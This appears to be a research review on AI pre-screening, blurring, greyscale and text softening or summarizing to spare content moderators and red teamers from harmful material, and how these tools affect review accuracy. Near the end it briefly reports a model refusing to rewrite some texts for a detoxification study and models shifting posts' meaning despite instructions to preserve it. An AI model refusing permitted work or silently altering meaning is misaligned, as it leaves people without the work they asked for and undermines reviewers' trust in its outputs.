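# Using AI critiques and pre-screening to spare human reviewers from harmful material: effects on the quality of oversight

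## Who has to look at harmful material, and how can a model spare them?

Online platforms and AI companies depend on people to look at violent, sexual and hateful material and decide what to do about it. Some judge posts that users have reported. Others sort examples for training a machine-learning model, or test whether they can get a chatbot to do something dangerous. A reviewer, broadly, is anyone who judges such material. Some reviewers become ill while doing this work.

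Companies and researchers have therefore used AI models to reduce reviewers' exposure to the material. A model can blur a picture, summarize a text, propose a verdict, or decide on an item itself so that no person sees it. But reviewers may need the withheld material to catch the model's mistakes, so a tool that makes their work less distressing can also make their judgments worse.

### The reviewers

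Platform moderators are the best-known reviewers of harmful material. They judge posts that users or automated systems flag, often in 10 to 30 seconds each and sometimes thousands of times in a shift (Spence and DeMarco, 2025, *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*). Their queues can mix banal items such as spam with hate speech, violence and sexual abuse. Data labellers do similar work, assigning categories to text and images so that a model can learn them. In Kenya, workers at the outsourcing company Sama labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence for OpenAI's safety screening of ChatGPT (Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Content Exposure*).

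Police investigators and forensic examiners view child sexual abuse material to classify offences and identify victims. Researchers have surveyed more of them than platform workers, so much of the evidence about exposure comes from them.

Red teamers test an AI system by posing as malicious users, coaxing out a harmful answer, documenting it and starting again. Pendse, Gergle and colleagues (2025) call this loop "interactional labor" in *When Testing AI Tests Us*. Raters score or compare a model's answers, and developers use these judgments in training.

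Moderation, labelling and red teaming jobs overlap. For *AURA*, Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) surveyed 67 content workers, interviewed 22 people and ran workshops with 14. Of the 67 surveyed, 25 did more than one of these jobs, and 41 spent 30 to 40 hours a week reviewing or generating content. The red teamers reported a median of 15 hours, though there were only nine of them. Hours are a poor measure of their burden because they also have to think up the material. One interviewee read white supremacist blogs to learn how people there talk. The researchers also found that the better someone was at breaking a model, the worse they could feel about what they had made it produce.

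### How good is the evidence of harm?

Since 2013, the American diagnostic manual for psychiatry has listed repeated viewing of traumatic material at work as a possible cause of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). It is much less clear how often such viewing leads to PTSD. *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025) notes that only a few recent studies exist and that researchers barely agree on what to measure.

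*I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025), the most careful recent study, first surveyed 166 moderators recruited through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. About 26% scored above the cutoff for probable PTSD, and 48.5% scored above the cutoff for depression. The study then compared 19 moderators in the United States with 26 data labellers and technical-support staff who did not expect distressing material in their jobs. About 26% of these moderators also screened positive for PTSD, compared with 15% of the other group, but the groups were too small to rule out chance as the reason for the difference.

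Trained interviewers also assessed everyone in the American sample, and they diagnosed current PTSD in one of the 19 moderators and none of the 26 others. Screening rates are evidently a poor substitute for diagnoses. Moderators did have more trauma symptoms than the comparison group, though mostly mild ones, and three moderators had a current mood disorder, compared with none in the other group. Three months later, the groups no longer differed in mood disorders. Nobody had assessed these people before they took the job, so moderators may have differed from the start.

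Other surveys give very different rates. Spence and DeMarco found moderate-to-severe distress in 24% of 160 moderators at one international company, while Abdelkadir and colleagues, using the same questionnaire, found it in 55% of 134 moderators across Africa. The first survey reached about 80% of the company's moderators, but the second recruited through moderators' online groups, where people with grievances may be more likely to answer. The African moderators also saw distressing content more often, and in interviews they described expired work permits, poor pay and confidentiality agreements that kept them from talking about the job. The two surveys don't show how much of the gap comes from the content.

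Conway, Redmond and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting the Protectors*, found probable depression in 27.7% of 661 British police officers and staff who deal with child abuse material, compared with 9.8% in an earlier survey of British police generally. PTSD levels were no higher than among other police who had experienced trauma.

A better test of whether exposure causes harm would follow people from their first day. *Ongoing Exposure to Distressing Material is Associated with Worsening Mental Health* (2026) comes closest, with 63 interviews of 21 British law-enforcement staff over their first 18 months. The staff reported growing reactions that resembled PTSD, depression and burnout. In Forensic Focus' *How Distressing Material Shapes Investigator Well-Being*, one of the researchers explains that the staff were new graduates with no previous exposure. The exposure therefore came before the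 reactions, but the interviews can't establish how common such reactions are, and other changes that come with a first job could also contribute. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, describes a stronger design that compares 20 analysts who view sexual violence and murder daily with 20 who do not, all assessed at the start and three times afterwards.

The case that red teaming harms the people who do it rests largely on analogy. Pendse and colleagues cite an experiment in which people gave electric shocks to a virtual learner and showed signs of stress even when the learner existed only as text. Pendse and colleagues give no symptom rates for red teamers, and *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) describes psychological research on red teamers as limited.

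This evidence makes it reasonable to treat the work as a hazard, but nobody yet knows how much of the distress would go away if reviewers no longer saw the images.

### One post and one conversation

When a user reports a video of a street beating, or a classifier (a model that sorts items into categories) flags it, a model may remove the video, clear it, or put it in a queue for a person. This is called filtering, or pre-screening, and it means the model handles some items alone and sends the rest to a reviewer.

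If the video does reach a reviewer, a model can help in four other ways:

- It can obscure the video by blurring it, draining the colour, muting the sound or covering faces.
- It can rewrite or summarize, so that the reviewer reads "two men kick a third, who is on the ground" and need not watch.
- It can attach a pre-label, a proposed verdict such as "graphic violence, remove", before the reviewer decides.
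- It can write a critique, an account of what is wrong with the item, for instance that the caption celebrates the attackers and so breaks the rule against glorifying violence.

The reviewer then chooses a rule and removes the video, leaves it up or passes it to someone senior. Suppose the caption was sarcastic and the person who posted the video was condemning the attack. A reviewer who sees the original might notice this, but one who sees only the summary and the pre-label has very little evidence of it.

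A conversation with an AI system goes through more steps before it reaches a human reviewer. For example, a red teamer posing as a jealous ex-partner might spend forty messages getting a chatbot to help find someone's new address, then save the transcript and note how serious the failure is. A classifier can also send ordinary users' transcripts for review. In either case, a rater reads the transcript and judges whether the chatbot broke its developer's policy. The developer may use that verdict to retrain the chatbot or to decide whether to release it.

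All five kinds of help also fit here. A model can choose which transcripts the rater sees, mask the most disturbing passages, condense forty messages into five lines, propose a severity score, or write a critique that points to the message where the chatbot gave in. A wrong rating can do more harm than a wrong decision about a video, which mostly affects that video, because the rating can go into the training data and teach the chatbot to repeat the mistake.

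Reviewers differ in how much help they want. One of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees viewed images unfiltered to understand the context, while another needed the black-and-white filter. Twenty-four of the 67 people surveyed could turn off video but never did.

### Why less exposure need not mean less harm

A reviewer's exposure to harmful material depends on the number of items, how vivid they are, and how long the reviewer spends on them. Filtering reduces the number of items, blurring makes them less vivid, and a summary can reduce both vividness and time.

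Reducing one part of the exposure can also increase another. If reviewers have to lift a blur before deciding, each item takes longer. A filter that settles the easy cases can leave a shorter queue made up mostly of the worst ones. An employer can also fill the time saved with more items. This is a realistic concern, since many of the workers Zhang and colleagues spoke to said their productivity was measured by hours worked or volume reviewed.

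Reducing exposure may help less than hoped, because studies have found an inconsistent link between exposure and symptoms. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, moderators who saw distressing content daily scored about 4.5 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly. Zhang and colleagues found that long unbroken stretches of work were associated with worse sleep. Gauthier and colleagues, however, found no clear link between daily hours and symptoms. Most of their moderators spent about four hours a day or less on distressing content, perhaps because employers capped it. This narrow range makes a link harder to detect.

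*The mental health of officials who regularly examine child sexual abuse material* (Mitchell, Gewirtz-Meydan and colleagues, 2023) also tested whether the amount of exposure matters, using a survey of 500 American investigators and others in the justice system. Their mental health was unrelated to how many years they had worked on such cases or how many days a month they viewed the material. Those who saw violent content had slightly more trauma symptoms, and those who saw a high number of videos had slightly more depression and anxiety. Having little control over their assignments was more strongly associated with poor mental health than either. Among the British police, likewise, feeling successful and supported mattered more than twice as much as exposure to the material or contact with victims and perpetrators. If these associations are causal, a tool that halves reviewers' exposure but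 takes away their say over the work could leave them no better off.

How vivid the material is also depends on the person reviewing it. *Associations between individual cognitive factors mode of exposure and depression symptoms* describes a survey of 99 crime analysts. Those who both heard and saw the material reported more depressive symptoms, as did those with vivid mental imagery. A reader with a strong imagination may picture what a summary leaves out.

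Plausible protections can fail. In *No Evidence of Protection* (McDonough, Lewitzka and colleagues, 2026), 202 online workers judged 32 images, most of them graphic. A randomly chosen half imagined a thick pane of bulletproof glass in front of the screen, a technique that guides for journalists recommend. It made no detectable difference to intrusive thoughts, anxiety or mood. The paper also reports similarly disappointing results from a trial of blurring and greying images, *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues, 2026). Anyone who claims that a tool protects reviewers needs to measure the reviewers' wellbeing as well as how much harmful material they saw.

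### What counts as good oversight

Oversight quality is how often human judgments are right, including on the items where the model is wrong. For example, a queue might contain 1,000 posts, of which 100 are truly harmful (a prevalence of 10%). A reviewer without help might decide as follows.

| | Reviewer removes it | Reviewer leaves it up |
|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful (100) | 90 caught | 10 missed |
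| Harmless (900) | 45 false alarms | 855 rightly left up |

Recall is the share of harmful items that the reviewer catches, here 90%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items wrongly removed, here 45 of 900, or 5%. Because harmless items are much more common, those 45 still make up a third of all removals. Overall accuracy is 94.5%, but high accuracy can be misleading, since a reviewer who removed nothing would score 90% with a recall of zero.

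Higher accuracy can hide a second failure, in which the reviewer corrects fewer of the model's mistakes. Say a model labels the same 1,000 posts and gets 960 right and 40 wrong. Without seeing its labels, the reviewer gets 909 of the 960 right and 36 of the 40. With the labels on screen, the reviewer gets 952 of the 960 right but only 8 of the 40. The reviewer's accuracy rises from 94.5% to 96%, but the model alone would also have scored 96%, so the reviewer is exposed to the material without improving on the model's accuracy.

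Automation bias and anchoring can both produce this pattern. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it, as when a driver follows the satnav past a "road closed" sign. Anchoring is the tendency to give a final answer close to the first one seen, whether it came from a person or a machine. For example, a house buyer who has read the asking price will tend to value the house near it, even if the seller chose the price arbitrarily. A pre-label can cause both biases, and a colleague's note can also cause anchoring.

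Over-reliance and under-reliance describe results, whatever the cause. Over-reliance means doing worse with help than without it on items where the model is wrong, as when someone types a surname correctly and then accepts a spellchecker's wrong correction. Under-reliance means still answering wrongly when the help is right, as when a cook ignores an accurate meat thermometer and serves undercooked chicken. To detect over-reliance, an experimenter needs to know how people do on the same items unaided, so a trial in which every reviewer sees the model's label can't detect it.

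## Does blurring or greying images protect reviewers without costing accuracy?

In May 2019 Facebook announced that it would let moderators blur pictures and video or mute the sound (Das, Dang and Lease, *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, 2020). Blurring makes intuitive sense because a moderator can often tell that a picture shows a corpse without seeing the wounds clearly. Researchers have tested such alterations on Google's moderators and on online workers, with weaker results than one would expect. The most careful experiments found no emotional benefit from a fixed blur or from greyscale, and a strong blur makes people clearly worse at the job.

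### How the alterations work

A fixed blur hides detail across the whole picture, and the reviewer can't remove it. The usual method, Gaussian blur, replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. A neighbour at distance d gets a weight proportional to exp(−d²/2σ²), so a larger σ (sigma) mixes in pixels from farther away and hides larger details. The same σ obscures a small picture more than a big one.

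Greyscale removes the colour from an image but keeps the shapes, on the theory that colour, especially the red of blood, makes a picture more upsetting. Reviewers lose information only where colour matters, for instance in telling a pool of blood from spilled water.

Stylization redraws an image as a painting or cartoon so that it looks less real. Written hate speech needs other methods because the harm comes from what the words mean.

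With interactive blur, a picture starts out heavily blurred and the reviewer can reduce the blur. Dang, Riedl and Lease (2018), in *But Who Protects the Moderators?*, proposed three ways to do this. Hovering clears the area under the mouse pointer while the pointer is there, clicking clears a patch permanently, and a slider changes the blur of the whole picture. They asked how little of a picture people need to see to judge it correctly. They released the software and planned an experiment, but at that point they had run only a pilot with harmless pictures.

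### Working moderators liked greyscale and disliked blur

In *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*, Karunakaran and Ramakrishan (2019) ran their experiment in Google's live review queues. Moderators reviewed unaltered images for two weeks. For the next two weeks, 76 of them reviewed greyscale images and 37 reviewed blurred ones. The researchers tracked review quality, handling time and mood. They measured mood with the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule, a common questionnaire on which people rate how strongly they feel ten positive emotions, such as "alert" and "inspired", and ten negative ones, such as "upset" and "scared". Each set is scored separately.

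Greyscale raised the moderators' positive mood, while blur lowered it, and moderators called blur frustrating. Neither changed their negative mood, though the groups were probably too small to reveal a modest change. According to Das and colleagues, moderators still flagged the most violent images effectively in greyscale, but blur reduced accuracy.

Later papers contradict themselves about the blur tested on Google's moderators. Lewitzka and colleagues, whose own trial is discussed below, say twice that it lowered positive mood and once that it raised it. The original study's abstract supports the decrease, since it describes full blur as "challenging to reviewers". Das and colleagues first say that moderators could clear an image by hovering over it, then treat the blur as fixed. The difference matters because if Google's moderators could lift the blur and still found it irritating, interactive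 blur may irritate other professionals too.

The study's great strength is that it followed moderators doing their real work. But they all saw unaltered images first, so a lighter workload or less gruesome material in the second fortnight could also have improved their mood.

### Blur that reviewers can lift

Das and colleagues ran a version of the experiment that Dang and colleagues had planned. They recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and had each sort nine pictures into "sex and nudity", "graphic content", "safe" or "other". A third of the pictures were pornographic, a third violent and a third harmless. Each worker used one of six versions of the task, then answered questions about their mood and how it would feel to do this work as a job.

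| Version | Accuracy compared with no blur | Workers who would feel "emotionally drained" |
|---|---|---|
| No blur | – | 40% |
| Fixed, medium (σ = 7) | 11.5 points lower | 30% |
| Fixed, strong (σ = 14) | 26.9 points lower | 19% |
| Strong, with slider | 4.5 points lower | 36% |
| Strong, click to reveal | 1.6 points lower | 51% |
| Strong, hover to reveal | 0.4 points higher | 18% |

The strong fixed blur reduced the share of correct judgments by more than 25 percentage points. The three controls restored accuracy to roughly the unblurred level, and chance could explain the small differences that remained. Completion times didn't differ detectably either, even though the click version took far more clicks.

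Das and colleagues conclude that interactive blur reduces the emotional impact of the work, and they recommend the hover control. Their evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. Workers with the slider reported a more positive mood than those without blur, and workers with the hover control expected less exhaustion. But negative mood and comfort were about the same in every version, and workers had to imagine how exhausting a whole job would be after seeing nine pictures. The groups may also have been small. The design called for 100 assignments per version, but the percentages in the exhaustion survey fit groups of roughly 30 to 38 people. With so many measures and so few people, a couple of favourable results could easily occur by chance.

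I would expect a reader to ask how much the workers actually saw.

The software logged clicks and mouse movements, but the paper doesn't report how much of each picture people uncovered. Someone who moves the pointer over the whole picture will judge it accurately because they have seen all of it. The controls may therefore have restored much of the exposure to harmful material along with the accuracy.

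### Cartoon filters on video

In *Exploring Intervention Techniques to Alleviate Negative Emotions during Video Content Moderation Tasks*, Lee, Seo and colleagues (2024) split 280 online workers evenly into seven groups. One group watched unaltered video, one watched it blurred, one watched it in greyscale, and one watched it through a filter that redrew every frame as a cartoon. A fifth group saw pleasant clips, such as ones of baby animals, between the unaltered task videos. The last two groups got motivational messages, one as text and the other as video. Everyone watched ten short clips of car crashes and answered 30 questions about the weather, the location and the number of cars.

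Workers who saw unaltered video answered 22.4 questions correctly on average, compared with 21.1 for greyscale, 18.0 for blur and 13.2 for the cartoon filter. However, none of the ten negative emotions rose significantly during the task in the cartoon group, whereas six rose with unaltered video, six with greyscale and five with blur.

The evidence that altering the video makes reviewers more comfortable is weak, so this may not be a straightforward trade of accuracy for comfort. Lee and colleagues tested each group's change in mood separately, but did not test whether one group's mood changed more than another's. Two groups can get worse by nearly the same amount even if only one of the changes is statistically significant. Lee and colleagues also used a stricter significance threshold to account for testing twenty emotions. By that standard, three negative emotions rose with unaltered video,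 two with blur, two with greyscale and none with the cartoon filter.

The loss of accuracy is harder to dismiss, though it may not occur in moderation. A cartoon filter could easily hide details such as rain or a third car and still leave it obvious that there was a crash.

Reviewers may not need to see less at all. The group shown pleasant clips watched every crash unaltered and answered 21.1 questions correctly, and irritability was the only negative emotion that rose significantly. If the result holds up, breaks to watch something cheerful could help about as much as the cartoon filter while reducing accuracy much less.

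In a follow-up, nine people did the task on three consecutive days. The three who watched with the cartoon filter averaged 45.7 correct answers out of 60, compared with 44.7 for the three who watched unaltered video. Lee and colleagues suggest that the online workers had rushed, while people under supervision took more care. They may be right, but groups of three are too small to establish it.

The clips were also mild. The researchers left out any crash that injured a person or an animal on screen, and many participants in the smaller studies said such videos were too familiar to upset them much. The filters did not change the sound, so one participant still found the videos frightening and wanted a way to filter out screams and crying babies.

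### The most careful test found no benefit

Lewitzka and colleagues measured distress more thoroughly. In two studies, American online workers acted as moderators. They learned rules modelled on Facebook's, passed a practice test and judged 32 images. Twenty-four showed disturbing content such as dead bodies, torture and cruelty to animals. Five, such as a picture of a soldier on a stretcher with no visible injury, looked ominous but broke no rule. The other three were neutral.

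Participants rated their mood and anxiety before and after the task. They then read science articles for five minutes and pressed a key whenever one of the images came to mind involuntarily. These intrusive memories are a common symptom of PTSD, and the earlier studies of blur and greyscale had not counted them.

In Study 1, Lewitzka and colleagues randomly assigned 309 people to unaltered, greyscale or blurred images. The task raised anxiety and negative mood and lowered positive mood to about the same degree in all three groups, which also had similar numbers of intrusive memories.

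A study can miss a real difference simply because it is too small. To check for this, Lewitzka and colleagues calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data:

Bayes factor = probability of the data if the alteration makes a difference ÷ probability of the data if it makes none

The Bayes factors were 0.05 for negative mood, 0.06 for positive mood, 0.04 for anxiety and 0.10 for the number of intrusive memories. A factor of 1 would favour neither hypothesis. These factors mean that the data are between 10 and 25 times as likely if the alteration makes no difference as they are if it makes one.

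These odds depend on how large a benefit is expected beforehand. Lewitzka and colleagues had little basis for predicting its size, so they used a standard default, and they acknowledge that this limits what the Bayes factors can show. The study could have missed a small benefit. The blur group had an estimated 42% more intrusive memories than the group with unaltered images, with a 95% confidence interval from 6% fewer to 112% more. A large protective effect is therefore unlikely, but blur could still make intrusive memories more common.

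In Study 2, 365 people chose one image format for the whole task, much as Facebook's moderators can choose to alter what they see. Seventy per cent chose unaltered images, 16% greyscale and 14% blur. About half of those who chose unaltered images said they wanted to judge accurately.

People who chose altered images again fared no better. They had 8.8 intrusive memories on average, against 9.2 for the others, and their anxiety rose by a similar amount. The Bayes factor was 0.13 for both measures. Positive mood also fell equally in the two groups. The result for negative mood is less certain. It slightly favoured altered images, and the Bayes factor of 0.41 is only weak evidence of no difference.

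The one clear difference was that people who had chosen altered images found their intrusive memories more distressing. Lewitzka and colleagues think that more sensitive people probably chose the altered images. If so, the comparison could have hidden a real benefit, because these people might have felt even worse without the blur. Study 2 can't rule this out, but Study 1, which assigned people at random, gives no sign of such a benefit for people in general.

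Nevertheless, 68% of participants who chose greyscale and 51% of those who chose blur said the alteration had softened the impact of the images. An employer who relies only on reviewers' opinions could easily conclude that a tool helps when it doesn't.

The studies have limits. Participants saw 32 still images in about half an hour, without the time pressure of the real job, and only about 6% of them had any experience as moderators. The researchers measured effects within minutes, so they couldn't detect any that build up over months. They also tested only fixed alterations, so participants couldn't lift the blur from a particular image. Fixed blur and greyscale did not provide immediate relief, but a blur that reviewers control might do better.

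### Why the earlier results looked better

Expectations may explain part of the difference. Google's moderators knew that their images had changed and could guess why, and people who expect relief often report it. Besançon and colleagues (2020) found that most artistic filters made surgical pictures less repulsive, but their viewers saw both versions and could probably tell which one they were supposed to prefer. In Lewitzka and colleagues' Study 1, by contrast, people saw only one format and didn't know that anyone expected it to help. Still, expectations can't explain everything, because people in Study 2 chose altered images in the hope of feeling better, but their measured mood was no better.

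Lewitzka and colleagues suggest that control also matters. A worker with a slider decides how much of each picture to see, whereas people in Study 2 made a single choice for all 32. Their suggestion would fit the survey of American investigators in which little control over assignments was associated with poor mental health. But nobody has separated the benefit of control from the benefit of seeing less. A researcher could do this by giving one group a slider and showing each person in a second group exactly what someone in the first had chosen to see.

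In the earlier studies, too, greyscale improved positive mood among Google's moderators and the slider improved it among online workers, but negative mood didn't change in either study. The questionnaire measures positive mood by how interested, alert or determined people feel, so someone adjusting a slider may well feel more alert and still be just as upset by the picture.

### Do people imagine what they can't see?

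Lewitzka and colleagues suspect that altered images fail to protect people because viewers fill in what is missing. Someone who sees a blurred figure on the ground may picture a dead body when the photograph shows a person asleep. In Study 1, people with blurred images reported putting a lot of effort into imagining the details, averaging 3.8 on a four-point scale. People with greyscale images reported putting less effort into imagining the colours, averaging 2.8.

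The explanation is plausible but unproven. The two groups answered differently worded questions, and Lewitzka and colleagues do not claim to have established the cause. In Study 2, people who had seen unaltered images also had clearer mental pictures afterwards than those who had seen altered ones (3.2 versus 2.8), so imagination evidently didn't restore everything the alteration had removed.

Ordinary social media users describe something similar. Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?*, built DIY-MOD, a browser extension that uses AI models to find and alter Reddit content that a particular user finds distressing, such as spiders or pictures of food. They showed 12 users pairs of altered posts and asked them to explain which they preferred. Users often rejected blur because it made them curious or left them to imagine the rest. One said that blurred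 text "makes me want to know more".

Some users preferred a painting-like version that showed the kind of scene without the details. Another liked a cover with a warning that explained why the image was hidden. A user who found crime scenes severely distressing wanted the picture covered completely. Rashed and Jahanbakhsh recorded preferences and did not measure mood. Their users could also scroll on, while a reviewer has to reach a verdict. Even so, a short explanation may be worth testing with reviewers, since it could satisfy their curiosity without showing them the image.

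### The cost in accuracy

Lewitzka and colleagues found almost no difference in accuracy with their milder alterations in Study 1, but they excluded people for misjudging images, so the comparison may have missed errors that the alterations caused. Of 14 images that clearly broke the rules, the remaining participants caught an average of 13.6 when the images were unaltered, 13.5 when they were blurred and 13.4 in greyscale. The researchers had excluded everyone who misjudged more than three of these images or any of the eight harmless ones, which removed 55 of the 369 people who took part. If blur led someone to mistake the soldier on the stretcher for a corpse, that person's answers were not counted.

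The three groups were almost equal in size, which suggests that blur didn't cause many more of these mistakes. But the score also leaves out the ten disturbing images on which people disagreed about the rules, such as one of a knife at someone's throat with no visible wound, and a lost detail matters most in cases like these. The researchers also adjusted the blur beforehand until test viewers could tell what the images showed, and an employer's automatic blur would not get that check.

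On this evidence, a strong blur that reviewers can't lift is hard to justify, because it makes them much less accurate and nobody has shown that it reduces distress. Greyscale is a reasonable option for reviewers who want it, since it seems to affect accuracy little, but employers shouldn't count it as protection. Hover-to-reveal blur should be tested with working moderators, in a trial that records how much of each image they uncover and includes the results of those who make mistakes.

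Some of Lee and colleagues' participants wanted a filter that would cover only the violent part of a scene. This would preserve more of the context, but a model would have to find the violent part and would sometimes get it wrong. When Rashed and Jahanbakhsh checked a sample of DIY-MOD's output by hand, about 89% of the image edits had succeeded, and about 7% of the altered images had lost something the user had not asked to avoid. DIY-MOD can also replace an object with a harmless one, such as a spider with a leaf. It labels every altered post, so a Reddit user knows something has changed. But a reviewer who sees a leaf where there was a knife will misjudge the picture unless they open the original.

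## Can reviewers judge a softened or summarized text as well as the original?

Softening a text is riskier than blurring a picture because the hurtful words are often what breaks the rule. If a model replaces a racial slur with "person", the comment becomes easier to read, but the reviewer may no longer have a reason to remove it.

A model can soften a few words or replace the whole text with a summary. Researchers have tested softened comments on people doing a moderation task. Most of the evidence on summaries comes from shoppers and search engine users, so it is a weaker guide to how reviewers would behave.

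### Hiding targets and softening insults

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *HateBuffer*, tested a tool that hides the target of a hateful comment and softens the insult. They recruited 80 Korean speakers, 11 of whom had moderated an online community. Each person rated how hateful 100 news comments were and decided whether to delete or keep each one. Half the comments were hateful and half were ordinary. The researchers divided the participants into four groups of 20:

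- The control group read the original comments, with the target highlighted and the offensive phrase underlined. One comment blamed women for "Korea's downfall".
- The second group saw a grey box over the target, so they couldn't tell whom the comment blamed.
- The third group saw the target but read a milder version of the offensive phrase, such as "embarrassing moment" for "downfall".
- The fourth group saw both changes and could click to reveal the original words.

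GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote ten paraphrases of each comment, and the researchers picked the three that best kept its meaning. They also marked and altered phrases in the ordinary comments, so that a grey box didn't reveal the answer.

None of the changes measurably improved mood. Park and colleagues used a scale from −24 to 24, on which higher scores mean more pleasant feelings relative to unpleasant ones. During the task, the control group's score fell from 12 to about 2, and the score of the group with the reveal option fell from about 10 to just below 0. Fatigue rose in every group, and the differences between groups could be due to chance. A modest benefit could easily go undetected in groups of 20, but these results show no sign of a large one. Even so, 75% of the people who rated the paraphrasing agreed that it had protected their wellbeing. Many people in Lewitzka and colleagues'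 trial had similarly credited the altered images.

The extra time may explain why softer words didn't help. The control group averaged 18 minutes and the paraphrasing group averaged 26. Park and colleagues suggest that people spent longer on each comment because they were trying to work out the original wording. One participant said that the paraphrase "a person with foggy mind" made the original insult easy to guess. A reviewer with a fixed daily quota would have to work about 44% longer at that pace.

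Some participants who read altered comments also said they felt more distant from the hateful views, a benefit that the mood scale wouldn't capture. Participants had worried that reading hateful comments would change their own opinions, and one person in the control group had begun to wonder whether some baseball players really had done something wrong. Park and colleagues didn't measure participants' opinions before and after, so the only evidence for this benefit is what participants said.

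### What 20 people per group can establish

| Group | Accuracy | Recall | False-alarm rate | Minutes | Severity of hateful comments (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original comments | 79% | 62% | 4% | 18 | 3.94 |
| Targets hidden | 75% | 54% | 4% | 18 | 3.56 |
| Insults paraphrased | 80% | 67% | 7% | 26 | 3.66 |
| Both, with reveal | 79% | 71% | 13% | 25 | 3.58 |

Park and colleagues found no significant differences in accuracy or recall, but their experiment was too small to support their conclusion that the tool "did not compromise moderation accuracy". People in the group with hidden targets caught 54% of the hateful comments, 8 percentage points less than the control group, but individual recall within the control group ranged from 5% to 98%.

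The standard deviations, which measure this variation, were 28 points in the control group and 31 in the group with hidden targets. They give the uncertainty in the difference between the two averages:

standard error = √(28²/20 + 31²/20) ≈ 9.3 points

A 95% confidence interval extends about twice that far on either side of the observed difference. Hiding the target could therefore have reduced recall by as much as 27 points or raised it by as much as 11. "No significant difference" means only that zero lies within this range. An 80% chance of detecting a true 8-point loss would have required roughly 210 people per group.

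The encouraging results are also uncertain. Recall was 9 points higher among people who could reveal the originals than in the control group, but the interval runs from 8 points lower to 26 points higher.

The higher recall also came with more false alarms. Park and colleagues don't report false-alarm rates in the table, but the rates can be calculated from the other figures. Because half the comments were hateful, accuracy is the average of recall and the share of ordinary comments kept. By this calculation, the group with the reveal option wrongly deleted about 13% of the ordinary comments, compared with 4% in the control group.

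In a queue of 1,000 posts, 100 of them hateful, these rates would mean catching 9 more hateful posts and deleting about 80 more harmless ones. The difference in false alarms could also be due to chance, but it fits with one participant in the paraphrasing group saying that she often deleted comments after "imagining the worst-case scenario".

The interviews show more directly how the alterations hid evidence. When people in the second and third groups looked back over their decisions, they wanted to delete some comments they had kept. Many of these contained slurs that the tool had covered or replaced with a neutral name. A grey box over the target hides both who the comment is about and what the commenter called them. Even without a slur, the decision can depend on the target, since blaming criminals for a country's downfall is an opinion about crime, while blaming women for it is hateful.

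Letting reviewers reveal the original solves this problem only if they do so. About half of the people interviewed from the fourth group often revealed the originals because they felt responsible for judging correctly. Another participant found it less stressful to skip them and revealed the offensive wording only twice. As with a blur that can be lifted, reviewers who often reveal the original are again exposed to the harmful material, and those who rarely do may miss the slurs.

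### Why lower severity ratings matter

All three groups that saw altered comments, including the people who could reveal the original words, rated the hateful comments as less severe than the control group did. These differences were statistically significant, unlike the differences in recall.

A reviewer who reads softened comments may still delete the right ones but rate them as less severe than they are, and on many platforms the penalty depends on severity. Suppose a platform deletes comments rated 3 or above and also suspends the author if the rating is 4 or above. A reviewer who would have rated the original a 4 may rate the softened version a 3, and the author would not be suspended. In AI testing, a lower score could lead a developer to put off fixing a chatbot's failure until after release.

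The control group's ratings may have been too high. The comments had no agreed severity score to check against, and someone who has just read a string of insults may judge the next one harshly out of anger. But the people a comment attacks will read the original, so its wording is part of the harm. And if some reviewers see softened comments while others see originals, two commenters could receive different penalties for the same words.

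Models soften some sentences far more than others, so an employer probably can't correct for the lower ratings by raising them all by the same amount.

### When nobody checks the paraphrases

Park and colleagues selected the paraphrases by hand, and people had already marked which words were offensive. A platform handling millions of comments would have to use a model for both tasks.

*What's Taboo for You?* (Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues, 2025) examined what a model does without that supervision. The researchers collected English sentences containing slang, insults and slurs and asked GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, to paraphrase them, without asking it to make them politer. Ten people with experience in linguistics then rated a sample of originals and paraphrases as polite, informal, derogatory or taboo, without knowing which was which.

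Of the sentences that the experts had rated derogatory, 59% became polite or informal after paraphrasing. Only 16% of the taboo sentences stayed taboo, and about half became informal. In one case, the model turned a greeting that contained a homophobic slur into "Hello, individual". Raters' inconsistency could explain some of the changes, but it would move sentences up the scale of offensiveness about as often as down, and most of the changes were downward.

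The ratings measure how the sentences sound, so they don't show how often a paraphrase would lead to a wrong verdict. But a reviewer who reads only "Hello, individual" can't tell that the original contained a slur.

A model that softens or summarizes a text may change its meaning even when told not to. The University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation* (2026) reports that models consistently shifted the direction of posts on contested topics despite instructions to preserve the original meaning.

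Some texts may have no version that is both faithful and inoffensive. *LLM in the Loop* (2025) asked GPT-4o mini to remove the toxicity from texts while keeping their meaning. The model repeatedly refused to rephrase some of them, and the study dropped those from its dataset. It concluded that some texts were either meaningless or impossible to detoxify. A platform can't drop such comments from its review queue, and they may well be the ones that most need removing.

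### How an accurate summary can mislead

A summary removes much more than a paraphrase does. Suppose a platform bans posts that reveal when someone's home will be empty. A user posts a ten-sentence complaint about a neighbour's hedge. The eighth sentence mentions that the neighbour, at number 14, is away until the 20th and never locks the back door.

A model summarizes a post as "A user complains that a neighbour's overgrown hedge is blocking the pavement." The summary is accurate and captures the post's main point, but it omits the neighbour's address and travel dates. The reviewer clears the post, and those details stay online.

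The summary contains no false statements, so checking for them wouldn't catch this error. The platform could tell the model to mention anything that might break a rule, and that would probably help. But the model would still have to recognize that the unlocked door matters. If it doesn't, it will probably misjudge the post and also leave the detail out of the summary, so human review would fail to correct the model's mistake.

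A reviewer who sees only a summary can still correct how the model applied a rule, but has little chance of catching details the model missed. If the summary mentions the unlocked door but the model wrongly concludes that the post is allowed, the reviewer can overrule it without reading the other nine sentences.

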